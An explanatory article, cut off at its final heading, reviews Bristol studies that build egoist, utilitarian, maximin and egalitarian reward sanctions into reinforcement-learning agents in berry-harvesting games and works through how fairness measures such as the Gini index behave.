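# Fairness and sustainability in simulated societies of agents that follow one or several ethical principles

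## What are these simulations, and which principles do they test?

A simulated society is a computer program in which artificial agents gather food, share it or keep it, and die. Computer scientists build these societies to study how cooperation starts and breaks down. Some also give the agents a principle, a general rule from moral philosophy about which outcomes or acts are better, and then measure how much each agent ends up with and how long the group survives. The usual setting is a harvesting game, in which agents move around a small grid, collect food and can often pass it to one another.

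The four most relevant principles are egoism, which seeks the best outcome for oneself; utilitarianism, which seeks the largest total well-being; maximin, which seeks the highest well-being for the worst-off agent; and egalitarianism, which seeks small differences between agents. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (2025), Jessica Woodgate and Nirav Ajmeri of the University of Bristol used a method they call PriENE to build all four into every agent of one society, then compared that society with others whose agents followed a single principle. This three-page paper is the most direct evidence so far on whether combining principles works better than following one.

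### One episode of the berry game

Woodgate and Ajmeri's game, Colours harvest, takes place on a grid where berries of several colours grow. Each agent can collect only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others, so the agents start out unequal. An agent can move, forage for a berry, eat one, or throw one to another agent. Throwing is the only way to move food between agents, and it works across the whole grid, so a well-supplied agent can feed a distant one whose colour is scarce. Each episode starts with a fresh grid and ends once every agent has died or after 200 time steps. Woodgate and Ajmeri ran 1,000 episodes.

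They give the numerical settings only in their published code, but two related games give an idea of the scale. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) put four agents and 12 berries on a grid of 8 by 4 squares in one game and 16 by 4 in the other. On the smaller grid, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short agents only from the ground. On the larger one, each agent has an allotment, and some allotments grow more than others.

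At each step of these games, the agents act one at a time in a fresh random order. Each agent observes its own health, its berries, the distance to the nearest berry and every agent's well-being, a number computed from health and berries carried. It then either moves one square, eats a berry or throws one (which requires health of at least 0.6), and it picks up a berry if one grows where it stands. Its health starts at 5.0, drops by 0.01 each step and rises by 0.1 when it eats. An agent dies and leaves the grid when its health reaches zero. Whenever an agent eats a berry, a new one grows at a random spot, so overharvesting cannot wipe out the supply, but berries that agents carry are not replaced until they are eaten.

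These printed figures are not quite consistent. At a loss of 0.01 a step, 5.0 points of health last 500 steps without food. Woodgate and colleagues stopped their episodes at 50 steps and still report average lengths of 38 to 48, so whole societies died out early. At least one setting in the runs probably differed from the printed value.

### How the agents learn

Agents learn whether to throw or hoard berries through reinforcement learning, rather than being programmed to do either. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In the related games, an ordinary agent gains 1 point for eating a berry and loses 1 for dying.

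The particular method is Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a* the agent keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of all the reward that will follow if it takes the action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new situation, α the size of the correction, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent values eating at 2.0. It eats, receives 1 point, and reaches a situation whose best action it values at 1.5. With γ at 0.99, the reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. With α at 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that figure, to about 2.05. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used the same discount in *Multi-agent Reinforcement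 Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of what it would count for now.

A table with an entry for every possible state of the grid would be far too long, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs one estimate per action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it might never learn that throwing a berry has any effect. Leibo and colleagues started with only random actions and reduced their share to one in ten.

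An agent of this sort learns only to increase its reward, so researchers who want it to act ethically add another term to that reward. In the Bristol studies, this term is a self-directed sanction, a bonus or penalty that the agent gives itself after judging its own act by a principle. Each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and behavior that earned high rewards early in training may not do so later.

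### From apples to berries

The harvesting games go back to two studies from DeepMind. Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering, in which two agents spend 1,000 steps collecting apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often in worlds where apples regrew slowly and less where they were plentiful.

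In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) changed how the resource regrows. In their "commons game", which researchers now usually call Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. The agents learned to pick so efficiently that the stock collapsed, and at the low point they gathered fewer than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The stock later recovered because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them picking, rather than because of any moral restraint.

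*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) introduced a variant of Gathering called Apple-Pear, in which one agent prefers apples, the other prefers pears, and they cooperate by leaving each other's preferred fruit alone. Colours harvest is similar, but colour limits what an agent can collect. Gathering itself is still in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which studies language models that write policies for game-playing agents, includes a version with about 120 places where apples grow.

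### The four principles

The agents in the 2017 games pursued only their own reward, which makes them egoists in the terms of moral philosophy. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, took egoism to mean that each individual adopts "his own greatest happiness as the ultimate end" of action, though he doubted whether it belonged among the methods of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) separates the descriptive claim that people pursue only their own welfare from the normative claim that they ought to. A plain DQN agent pursues only its own reward but holds no view about what it ought to do, so an egoist society in these experiments is a control group. The standard objection to the normative claim is that it is partial. As Kraut (1998) puts it in *Egoism and altruism*, no fact about oneself justifies leaving everyone else out of one's ultimate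 end.

Woodgate and Ajmeri cite John Stuart Mill for utilitarianism, whose ultimate end he described as an existence as free from pain and as rich in enjoyment as possible. Their survey of principles used in computer science, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2024), gives a working definition in which an act is right if and only if it maximises the total expected utility of everyone it affects. A familiar objection is that the total can rise while a minority suffers. If well-being is a count of berries, one more berry adds the same amount to the total whether it goes to a starving agent or a full one.

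Maximin comes from John Rawls, who argued in 1958 that where an unequal distribution does not benefit everyone, those who benefit least should have priority. Critics find it too cautious, which Woodgate and Ajmeri illustrate with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One gamble offers a 70 per cent chance of gaining £100 and a 30 per cent chance of losing £30, and a second offers an even chance of gaining or losing £10. Under maximin, only the worst outcome counts, so the second gamble is better, even though its expected value is zero and the first gamble's is £61.

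For egalitarianism, the Bristol papers draw on Reuben Binns's 2018 work on fairness in machine learning. On his account, human beings are in some fundamental sense equal, and society should avoid or correct certain forms of inequality. In a game, this becomes a preference for equal shares. Philosophers raise the levelling-down objection, which is that one can reach equality by taking from the better-off and giving nothing to anyone. A similar problem occurs in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identified cases in which constraints meant to make automated decisions fairer left certain groups significantly worse off.

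### Rules inside agents and yardsticks outside them

Perolat and colleagues scored their societies in ethical terms, with a "utilitarian" measure of total reward and a separate measure of equality, but their agents did not follow ethical principles. In a PriENE agent, a principle is a rule that feeds into the agent's own learning. The Bristol studies use principles both to guide agents' learning and to measure outcomes. Woodgate and colleagues justify their measure of inequality by egalitarianism, their measure of the lowest individual score by Rawls, and their measure of total gain by utilitarianism.

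Because of this overlap, a high minimum in a society of maximin agents is partly a check that the training worked. An improvement on a measure other than the agents' own principle is more informative. Agents may still not do well on their own principle's measure, because the rule applies to what changed in a single step, while the measure covers what all the agents did over a whole episode. In the PriENE experiment, the worst-off agent did best in the egalitarian society, not the maximin one.

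### Why not let agents copy what others do?

Agents could also learn good conduct from the behaviour around them. *NormGym* (2026) tests this by placing a newcomer in a community with a hidden norm, which it must infer from how the others behave and whom they punish. There are 50 such norms, covering matters such as access and seat allocation.

Woodgate and Ajmeri object that an agent trained this way adopts whatever injustice it finds. Their argument, which they take from the business ethicists Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, rests on David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Observed behaviour and stated preferences are descriptive facts, and purely descriptive premises cannot validly imply what anyone ought to do. An agent that learns only from such facts may behave well or badly, but nothing in its training justifies its conduct, so the designer needs a principle with independent support.

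Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the point with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They remark that the same machine could have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had been trained on a jostling New York crowd. It behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians, so the choice of data already involved an ethical judgement. Kim and colleagues also reject the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, which might otherwise justify deriving ethics from observed behaviour, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

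The argument is sound, but it supports less than the Bristol papers sometimes suggest. It shows that a norm needs a justification, but not whether maximin or any other principle has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the same gap as an objection to systems trained on human preferences, and adds that treating human values as a utility function is itself a normative commitment. That point applies equally to a game that reduces well-being to health and berries. The experiments do not test the case against copying, which remains philosophical. The PriENE study compares different rewards, and none of its five societies consists of imitators.

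### Why more than one principle?

Designers can choose from many ethical principles to build into agents. Woodgate and Ajmeri's survey of 81 papers sorts 21 principles into a tree, with branches for rules and duties, character, and consequences. They left out egoism because they held that ethics involves concern for others, though a year later they included it among the four principles in PriENE. They found difficulties with every principle they examined and concluded that no single theory can settle how to program an ethical machine.

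Principles also conflict. Take three agents and three invented ways in which an episode might end:

| Outcome | Well-being of the three agents | Total | Worst-off | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich but unequal | 2, 10, 18 | 30 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate | 5, 8, 14 | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Level | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

A utilitarian picks the rich outcome, and a follower of maximin picks the moderate one. A strict egalitarian picks the level outcome, even though every agent would be better off under the moderate one. If the agents are egoists, the first wants the moderate outcome and the other two want the rich one.

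Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, adds a political reason for using several principles. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and a machine built on one doctrine may impose it on those who reject it. This is a reason to consider several views, but it does not show how to combine them. The survey cites the philosopher Jason Brennan, who compares moral theories to programming languages, where one uses whichever suits the problem. PriENE's agents instead average their principles' evaluations after every act, on the assumption that the weaknesses of each principle will partly cancel out.

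## How does an ethical principle become a reward?

A learning agent needs a numerical reward after every act, but a principle such as maximin only ranks outcomes. To turn that ranking into a reward, the Bristol researchers have each agent compare the society just before its act with the society just after it. They first did this in RAWL·E, the method used in their 2024 study, where agents follow only maximin. They then extended it to several principles in PriENE.

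### From an act to a sanction

Woodgate and colleagues build a RAWL·E agent from three parts. The interaction module contains the deep Q-network and selects acts, the ethics module scores them, and the norms module records the agent's habits as if-then rules. One turn runs as follows:

1. The agent observes its surroundings and the well-being of every agent, and its network selects an act.
2. The agent acts and receives the environment's reward, *r*.
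3. The ethics module takes two lists of everyone's well-being, one from before the act and one from after it, and reduces each list to a single number. For maximin, that number is the lowest entry.
4. The module compares the two numbers and returns a self-directed sanction, *F*.
5. The agent adds the sanction to the reward and learns from the sum, *r′*.

In symbols, with *m* for the lowest well-being before the act and *m′* for the lowest after it:

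$$F = \begin{cases} +\xi & \text{if } m' > m \\ 0 & \text{if } m' = m \\ -\xi & \text{if } m' < m \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r' = r + F$$

The constant ξ is 0.4 in RAWL·E. Woodgate and colleagues compare a positive sanction to the happiness of helping others and a negative one to guilt, but the learning algorithm treats the sanction like any other reward. The sum *r′* replaces *r* in the Q-learning update. Because that update passes value back to earlier actions, an agent can learn to walk towards a berry that it will later throw to a hungry neighbour, even though the walk earns no positive sanction.

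The size of ξ matters because the sanction competes with the rewards for gathering. A RAWL·E agent receives 0.8 for picking up a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. If the throw raises the lowest well-being, the total is 0.9, slightly more than the reward for picking. With ξ at 0.2, the total would be 0.7, less than the immediate reward for picking. (An ordinary agent in the comparison society gets 1.0 for picking and 0.5 for throwing.) Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that adding rewards in this way puts different objectives on one numerical scale and so implicitly compares them. Maximin itself includes no rule for weighing a berry in one's own bag against an improvement for the worst-off.

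### The three formulas

Both methods adapt a utility function from Leben's (2020) *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*. Leben proposed it to judge whether classifiers, such as programs that predict which prisoners will reoffend, treat groups fairly. He approached this as a problem of dividing goods, in which a central planner divides a total *S* between Alice and Bob. The utility function measures how well off each person would be under each possible division, and a principle is a procedure for choosing among the divisions. A utilitarian chooses the division with the largest sum of utilities. A prioritarian, Leben's name for a follower of maximin, chooses the one with the largest minimum utility. An egalitarian chooses the one that comes closest to giving each person an equal share of *S*.

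Woodgate and Ajmeri turn these procedures into three numbers that an agent can compute at any moment. Writing *u*ᵢ for the utility of agent *i*, *n* for the number of living agents and μ for their average utility, the formulas are:

$$UT = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \qquad\quad MA = \min_i u_i \qquad\quad EG = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |u_i - \mu|$$

*UT* is the formula for utilitarianism, *MA* for maximin and *EG* for egalitarianism. Higher values of *UT* and *MA* are better, but *EG* should be low because it measures the distance from perfect equality. Egoism needs no formula of its own, because the ordinary reward *r* already covers it.

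The adaptation changes Leben's principles in two ways. First, Leben's planner compares every possible division and picks the best, whereas a PriENE agent only checks whether its last step made things better. Second, PriENE's egalitarianism concerns equality of well-being rather than of goods. The agent applies it to consequences, like the other two principles, whereas Leben classes it as deontological, meaning that it rests on people's rights.

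Leben also allows weights for need, which PriENE's formulas omit. These weights can change which outcome a utilitarian prefers. If Alice and Bob have $10 to share and every dollar counts the same, a utilitarian is indifferent between the divisions, since each adds up to $10. If an extra dollar means less to the person who already has more, the utilitarian prefers $5 each.

### Four agents and one berry

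Suppose four agents hold 6, 3, 2 and 1 berries, and that well-being is, for the moment, just the number of berries. The average is 3, so *EG* is 3 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. The table gives the three numbers after each of three possible acts, with the sign of the resulting sanction in brackets.

| Act | Berries afterwards | *UT* | *MA* | *EG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
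| The richest throws a berry to the poorest | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 12 (0) | 2 (+) | 4 (+) |
| The richest picks another berry | 7, 3, 2, 1 | 13 (+) | 1 (0) | 7.5 (−) |
| The second-richest throws a berry to the poorest | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 (0) | 2 (+) | 6 (0) |

When the richest agent throws a berry to the poorest, the total stays at 12, so the utilitarian sanction is zero, while the maximin and egalitarian sanctions are positive. When the richest agent picks another berry instead, the utilitarian sanction is positive, the maximin sanction is zero because the poorest agent still has one berry, and the egalitarian sanction is negative.

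The last row shows a weakness in the egalitarian formula. An agent with three berries has given one to an agent that had only one, which most people would call a step towards equality. But the giver has moved one berry away from the average and the receiver one berry closer to it, so *EG* does not change and the giver gets no sanction. Inequality has still fallen by the experimenters' own measure, since the Gini index, which the Bristol researchers use to score whole societies, drops from 0.33 to 0.25.

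### Hunger, timing and death

In the RAWL·E games, well-being depends on health as well as berries:

$$\text{well-being} = \frac{\text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{berries}}{0.01}$$

The two constants are the health gained from a berry and the health lost per step, so the result is the number of steps the agent could survive on its current health and berries. An agent with 5.0 points of health and two berries has 520 steps left. Woodgate and colleagues print the divisor as −0.01, which would make every agent's well-being negative, but they describe the measure as the number of days an agent has left to live, so the minus sign must be a mistake.

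Eating a berry does not change this number, because the agent gains 0.1 in health and loses a berry worth 0.1. Throwing a berry to another agent does not change it either, because the throw moves ten steps of life from one agent to the other. Only picking up a berry increases it. If PriENE uses the same measure, its utilitarian sanction in practice rewards gathering and does not directly encourage sharing. Sharing might still keep a neighbour alive to gather more berries later, but those berries would count in the comparison made after the neighbour's act, not after the giver's.

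Hunger complicates the signs further. On the printed settings, each step costs an agent as much well-being as a tenth of a berry. The pseudocode for RAWL·E takes the second list right after the agent's own act, and the agent's health drops during its own turn. The agent therefore has its own hunger in the comparison, with some odd effects:

- The worst-off agent lowers the minimum simply by getting hungrier. If it finds one berry every ten steps, its well-being holds steady over time, yet it collects nine penalties and one bonus, a net −3.2. The agent that maximin is supposed to protect receives most of the penalties.
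- Under egalitarianism, a rich agent earns a bonus for walking about and getting hungrier. In the example, the richest agent drops from the equivalent of 6 berries to 5.9, and *EG* falls from 6 to 5.9. This is the levelling-down objection on a very small scale.
- Under utilitarianism, every act other than picking up a berry brings a penalty, including a throw that saves a life.

If the second list were instead taken at the end of the round, after everyone had moved, each agent's sanction would also depend on what the others did. If one agent fed the poorest, all four would collect the bonus. This difficulty is common in multi-agent learning. *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a football exercise where one team tries to keep the ball from another, lists dividing reward fairly by contribution among the reasons its task is hard.

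Deaths would matter too, because PriENE's formulas cover only living agents. Suppose the four agents have 6, 3, 2 and 0, and the last one starves. The minimum among the survivors is then 2 rather than 0, and *EG* drops from 7 to about 4.7. An agent that compared the values before and after the death would receive a positive sanction under both maximin and egalitarianism. This cannot happen if the program finishes the comparison before it removes the dead agent from the grid.

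### What does the penalty punish?

Woodgate and colleagues describe RAWL·E's penalty inconsistently. In their equation and pseudocode, the agent receives −0.4 when the lowest well-being falls. In their list of rewards, the agent receives it if it "could have improved the minimum experience but did not", which they explain as choosing another act when a helpful one was available. The reward table in the published paper lists the penalty under "Did not improve minimum experience", which could cover any act that leaves the minimum unchanged. The appendix to the full version repeats that entry but adds a separate reward of zero for making no difference.

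The three readings lead to different sanctions in ordinary situations:

| Situation | Penalty if the minimum fell | Penalty if it did not rise | Penalty if the agent could have raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich agent picks a berry when it could have fed the poorest | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| An agent with nothing to give walks on, and the minimum stays the same | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The worst-off agent, with no berry in reach, gets hungrier | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

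The first reading penalises making the worst-off worse off. The third penalises failing to help, which demands more of agents and gives them a stronger incentive to help. Under the first, the rich agent in the top row gets 0.8 for the berry and 0.9 for feeding the poorest. Under the third, it gets only 0.4 for the berry, so the advantage of sharing grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The third reading is also fairer to the agent in the bottom row, which has done nothing wrong.

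The first reading is the most likely. It matches the equation, the pseudocode and the appendix, and Woodgate and Ajmeri also describe PriENE's sanctions as indicating whether utility improved, worsened or did not change. Under the third reading, an agent would have to work out what would have followed from each act it did not take to know whether it could have helped, but in the pseudocode the ethics module receives only the two lists of well-being. The published code would show which rule the agents learned from, so it is the best starting point for reproducing the results.

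### Why the sign is not enough

On any of these readings, the sanction is the same size whether an act raises the minimum by a little or a lot. Over an episode, the agent is therefore rewarded for the number of improvements minus the number of setbacks, not for how well off the worst-off agent ends up.

Suppose the lowest well-being in one society goes from 1 to 5, then to 4, then to 6. The sanctions are +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, for a total of 0.4. In another society, the lowest well-being goes from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4, which earns three bonuses totaling 1.2, though the worst-off member ends with 4 rather than 6. An agent that learned perfectly from these sanctions would prefer the second course, even though an experimenter who scored the final minimum would prefer the first.

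Using only the sign of a change has a practical advantage. Changes in the total, the minimum and the summed distance from the average can differ widely in size, so a designer who kept the sizes would have to rescale them before combining the principles. With signs, each principle counts equally. The loss of information about size is also limited in the berry games, where a single throw moves only one berry. It would be more serious in a world where one act could transfer a day's food or a year's. But even in the berry games, hunger is measured in tenths of a berry and food in whole berries, and using the sign makes them count the same.

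### What theory says about added rewards

Reward shaping, the general name for adding a term to the environment's reward, began as a way to speed up learning. If the real reward comes only at the end of a long task, a designer can add small rewards along the way. However, these added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

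Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an addition is safe. Call a policy optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. The optimal policy is sure to stay optimal if the added term has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the potential, gives every state a number, much as a map gives every place a height, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The reason is that the added terms cancel. Over an episode of *T* steps, they sum to

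$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change the potential of its starting state, Φ(*s*₀), and the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero. The added terms therefore sum to the same amount whatever route the agent takes, and it gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added term may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

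The Bristol sanctions do not have this form, as the two societies with rising minimums show. The guarantee would defeat the purpose of an ethical reward, because a potential-based sanction would leave an egoist's optimal policy as selfish as before and at most change how fast the agent found it. Anyone who adds ethics to a reward wants a different policy to be optimal, so they cannot rely on the theorem and have to test by experiment whether the new policy is the intended one. The theorem also assumes a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, whereas in these games the other agents are learning too.

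The same algebra suggests a sanction that would fit the stated goal better. If Φ is the lowest well-being in the society and keeps its true value at the end of the episode instead of being set to zero, then without discounting the sanctions add up to the final minimum minus the initial one. The agent therefore gains most by leaving the worst-off as well off as possible. The first society above would earn 5 and the second 3, which is the right order. Neither Bristol study tests such a variant.

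### A sanction that varies in size

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used an added reward that varies in size. Woodgate and Ajmeri cite their paper for the idea of shaping. Wu and Lin compare the agent's policy with one they derive from records of human behaviour. The agent receives a penalty if it is more likely than people to do something they hardly ever do, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to do something they nearly always do. Both shrink towards zero as the agent's policy approaches the human one.

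In one of their tests, a robot crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying. When the robot moves onto a baby's square, it comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The ordinary reward is 20 points for reaching the milk and −1 for each step that doesn't reach it, with nothing for the babies, so 48,620 routes are equally good. With the added reward, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more crying babies than the simulated humans it learned from, which were random walkers that followed the same two rules 95 per cent of the time.

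The test shows that an added reward can produce the behaviour its designers want even without the theorem's guarantee, at least for one agent in a small world. But Wu and Lin get their standard from what people do, assuming that most human behaviour is ethical. The Bristol researchers set out to avoid this step from "is" to "ought".

### What the agents have to know

Wu and Lin's robot needs a record of human behaviour, while a RAWL·E or PriENE agent needs to know how well off everyone is before and after each action. The games provide this information directly and in a common unit, the number of steps each agent has left to live. A step means the same for every agent, so it is easy to add the numbers up or find the lowest, whereas people disagree about how to compare one person's well-being with another's.

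Outside a simulation, an agent would have to estimate these numbers from what it could see nearby, and a mistake about who is worst off could turn a bonus into a penalty. In future work, Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to have agents infer others' well-being from local information alone.

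## How are fairness and sustainability measured?

After training, researchers run a society for many episodes and score the results. Woodgate and Ajmeri use five measures. If *x*ᵢ is the number of berries agent *i* has accumulated by the end of an episode and *N* is the number of agents, the first four are:

$$\text{Gini index} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_{i}x_i} \qquad \text{minimum experience} = \min_i x_i$$

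$$\text{maximum experience} = \max_i x_i \qquad\qquad \text{social welfare} = \sum_i x_i$$

The fifth, robustness, is the number of steps until all the agents die or time runs out. Woodgate and Ajmeri count the Gini index and the minimum as measures of fairness, and the other three as measures of sustainability. Higher is better for every measure except the Gini index, where lower is better.

### Scoring one throw

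The four agents from the last section hold 6, 3, 2 and 1 berries. The gaps between the six possible pairs are 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair twice, so the top of the fraction is 32 and the bottom is 2 × 4 × 12 = 96. The Gini index is therefore 0.33. If the richest agent throws a berry to the poorest, the four hold 5, 3, 2 and 2, the gaps add up to 10, and the index falls to 20/96, or 0.21.

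The throw also raises the minimum from 1 to 2 and leaves the total at 12. But it lowers the maximum from 6 to 5, which counts as a loss of sustainability under Woodgate and Ajmeri's classification. They give no reason for treating a high maximum as a sign of sustainability, and it is hard to think of one, because for a given total the maximum is highest when one agent has everything.

Episode length does not account for earlier deaths, because an episode ends only when the last agent dies. If three agents starve at step 20 and the fourth lives to step 200, the society scores 200, the same as if all four had lived to step 200. Adding up the steps each agent lived would distinguish the two cases, with totals of 260 and 800.

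The total also depends on how long a society lasts, because a longer run gives it more time to gather. Perolat and colleagues divide the total by the number of steps. By that measure, a society that gathers 60 berries in 100 steps does better than one that gathers 80 in 200.

### Two measures of inequality can disagree

Another common measure of inequality is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

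$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

For 6, 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 3 and the squared distances from it are 9, 0, 1 and 4. Their average is 3.5, and the square root of that is 1.87. Dividing by the mean gives a ratio of 0.62. The table gives this ratio and the other measures for several distributions. It also gives *EG*, the summed distance from the average, which PriENE's agents use as their egalitarian rule.

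| Berries | Gini index | σ/μ | *EG* | Minimum | Maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 5, 3, 2, 2 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 9, 4, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 8.5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |

The distribution 6, 2, 2, 2 is more equal than 5, 4, 2, 1 by the Gini index but less equal by the ratio, and *EG* is the same for both. The ratio squares each distance from the mean, so one agent far above the rest raises it a lot. Someone worried about a single very rich agent might prefer the ratio, while the minimum is more useful to someone worried about the poorest.

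### Why four agents are too few for the usual scale

Woodgate and colleagues describe a Gini index of 1 as perfect inequality, but a society of four cannot reach it. If one agent has all 12 berries, the gaps add up to 36 and the index is 72/96, or 0.75. The highest possible value for *N* agents is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.92 for the twelve in one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments. Equality scores have the same problem because they are usually 1 minus the Gini index. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes an equality score of 0 as one agent taking all the rewards, but Perolat and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0.25 when one of four agents takes everything.

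The usual correction is to multiply the index by *N*/(*N* − 1). This raises the index for 6, 3, 2, 1 from 0.33 to 0.44, and for 5, 3, 2, 2 from 0.21 to 0.28. The correction never changes the ranking of societies of the same size, so it matters mainly when sizes differ.

Societies can differ in size because agents die. If four agents have 6, 3, 2 and 0 units and the last one starves, the Gini index is 0.43 with the dead agent included and 0.24 without it. Correcting for size raises these figures to 0.58 and 0.36, so leaving out the dead agent still makes the society look much more equal. The PriENE paper does not specify which agents its Gini index covers.

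### Better for everyone, but less equal

Suppose the four agents in a society go from having 2 units each to having 9, 4, 3 and 3. Every agent is better off, so the minimum, maximum and total all rise. Yet the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.25, so by this measure the society has become less fair.

In the reverse change, all four agents lose berries until each has two. The levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named, applies to such cases. If equality is good in itself, this loss must be an improvement in at least one respect, but it seems absurd to call a change an improvement when it helps no one.

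Egalitarians usually reply that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better overall. They can value well-being too, and so prefer 9, 4, 3, 3 overall while still regretting its inequality. Some, such as Larry Temkin, also reject the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For instance, one may think it unjust that the wicked prosper while the good suffer, even if no alternative would be better for anyone.

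The first reply is enough for reading these experiments. A low Gini index alone does not recommend a society, because the total and the minimum matter too. But the reply leaves open how much well-being a gain in equality is worth. The economist Amartya Sen proposed one answer, multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini index. Under that formula, 9, 4, 3, 3 scores 3.56 and 2, 2, 2, 2 scores 2. But 6, 3, 2, 1 also scores 2, so its four extra berries exactly make up for its inequality. People who weigh equality differently will want a different formula. The Bristol researchers report their measures separately and leave the trade-off to the reader.

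### Berries gathered, eaten or held?

All these formulas are applied to some quantity, and the choice of quantity can reverse the result. For example, two agents might start with 5.0 health and live for 50 steps under the printed rules of RAWL·E's games. Agent A gathers ten berries, eats six and throws four to agent B. B gathers two itself, eats one of its six berries and keeps five.

| What the researcher counts | Agent A | Agent B | Gini index |
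|---|---|---|---|
| Berries gathered | 10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Berries eaten | 6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Berries held at the end | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Days left to live | 510 | 510 | 0 |

A is richer than B if we count berries gathered or eaten, but poorer if we count berries held. Both have the same number of days left to live, which is RAWL·E's measure of well-being.

Measuring inequality by days left to live also tends to make a healthy society look equal. If the four agents with 6, 3, 2 and 1 berries each have 5.0 points of health, they have 560, 530, 520 and 510 days left, and the Gini index is only 0.02. With 0.05 points of health each, they have 65, 35, 25 and 15 days left, and the index is 0.29, because the same berries matter more to agents close to starvation. This is arguably a strength of the measure, but it means a low index may reflect good health rather than sharing.

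Woodgate and colleagues measure both days left to live and berries eaten, and the two can give different results. The worst-off agent in their maximin society had significantly more days left to live than its counterpart in the comparison society, but had not eaten significantly more berries. In PriENE, Woodgate and Ajmeri use only "accumulated" berries and don't define whether an agent accumulates a berry by picking, receiving, holding or eating it. If only picking counts, throwing a berry to another agent doesn't raise the receiver's score.

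None of these variables records who did the work. Agent A gathered ten of the twelve berries, although both agents ended with the same number of days. Two studies that use Cleanup, a game in which agents must clear waste to provide a public good, measure work separately. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) also counts the waste cells that the agents clean, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* scores how evenly they share the labour, from 0 when one agent does all of it to 1 when everyone does the same amount. The berry games could similarly count throws.

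### Scoring a society by its own rule

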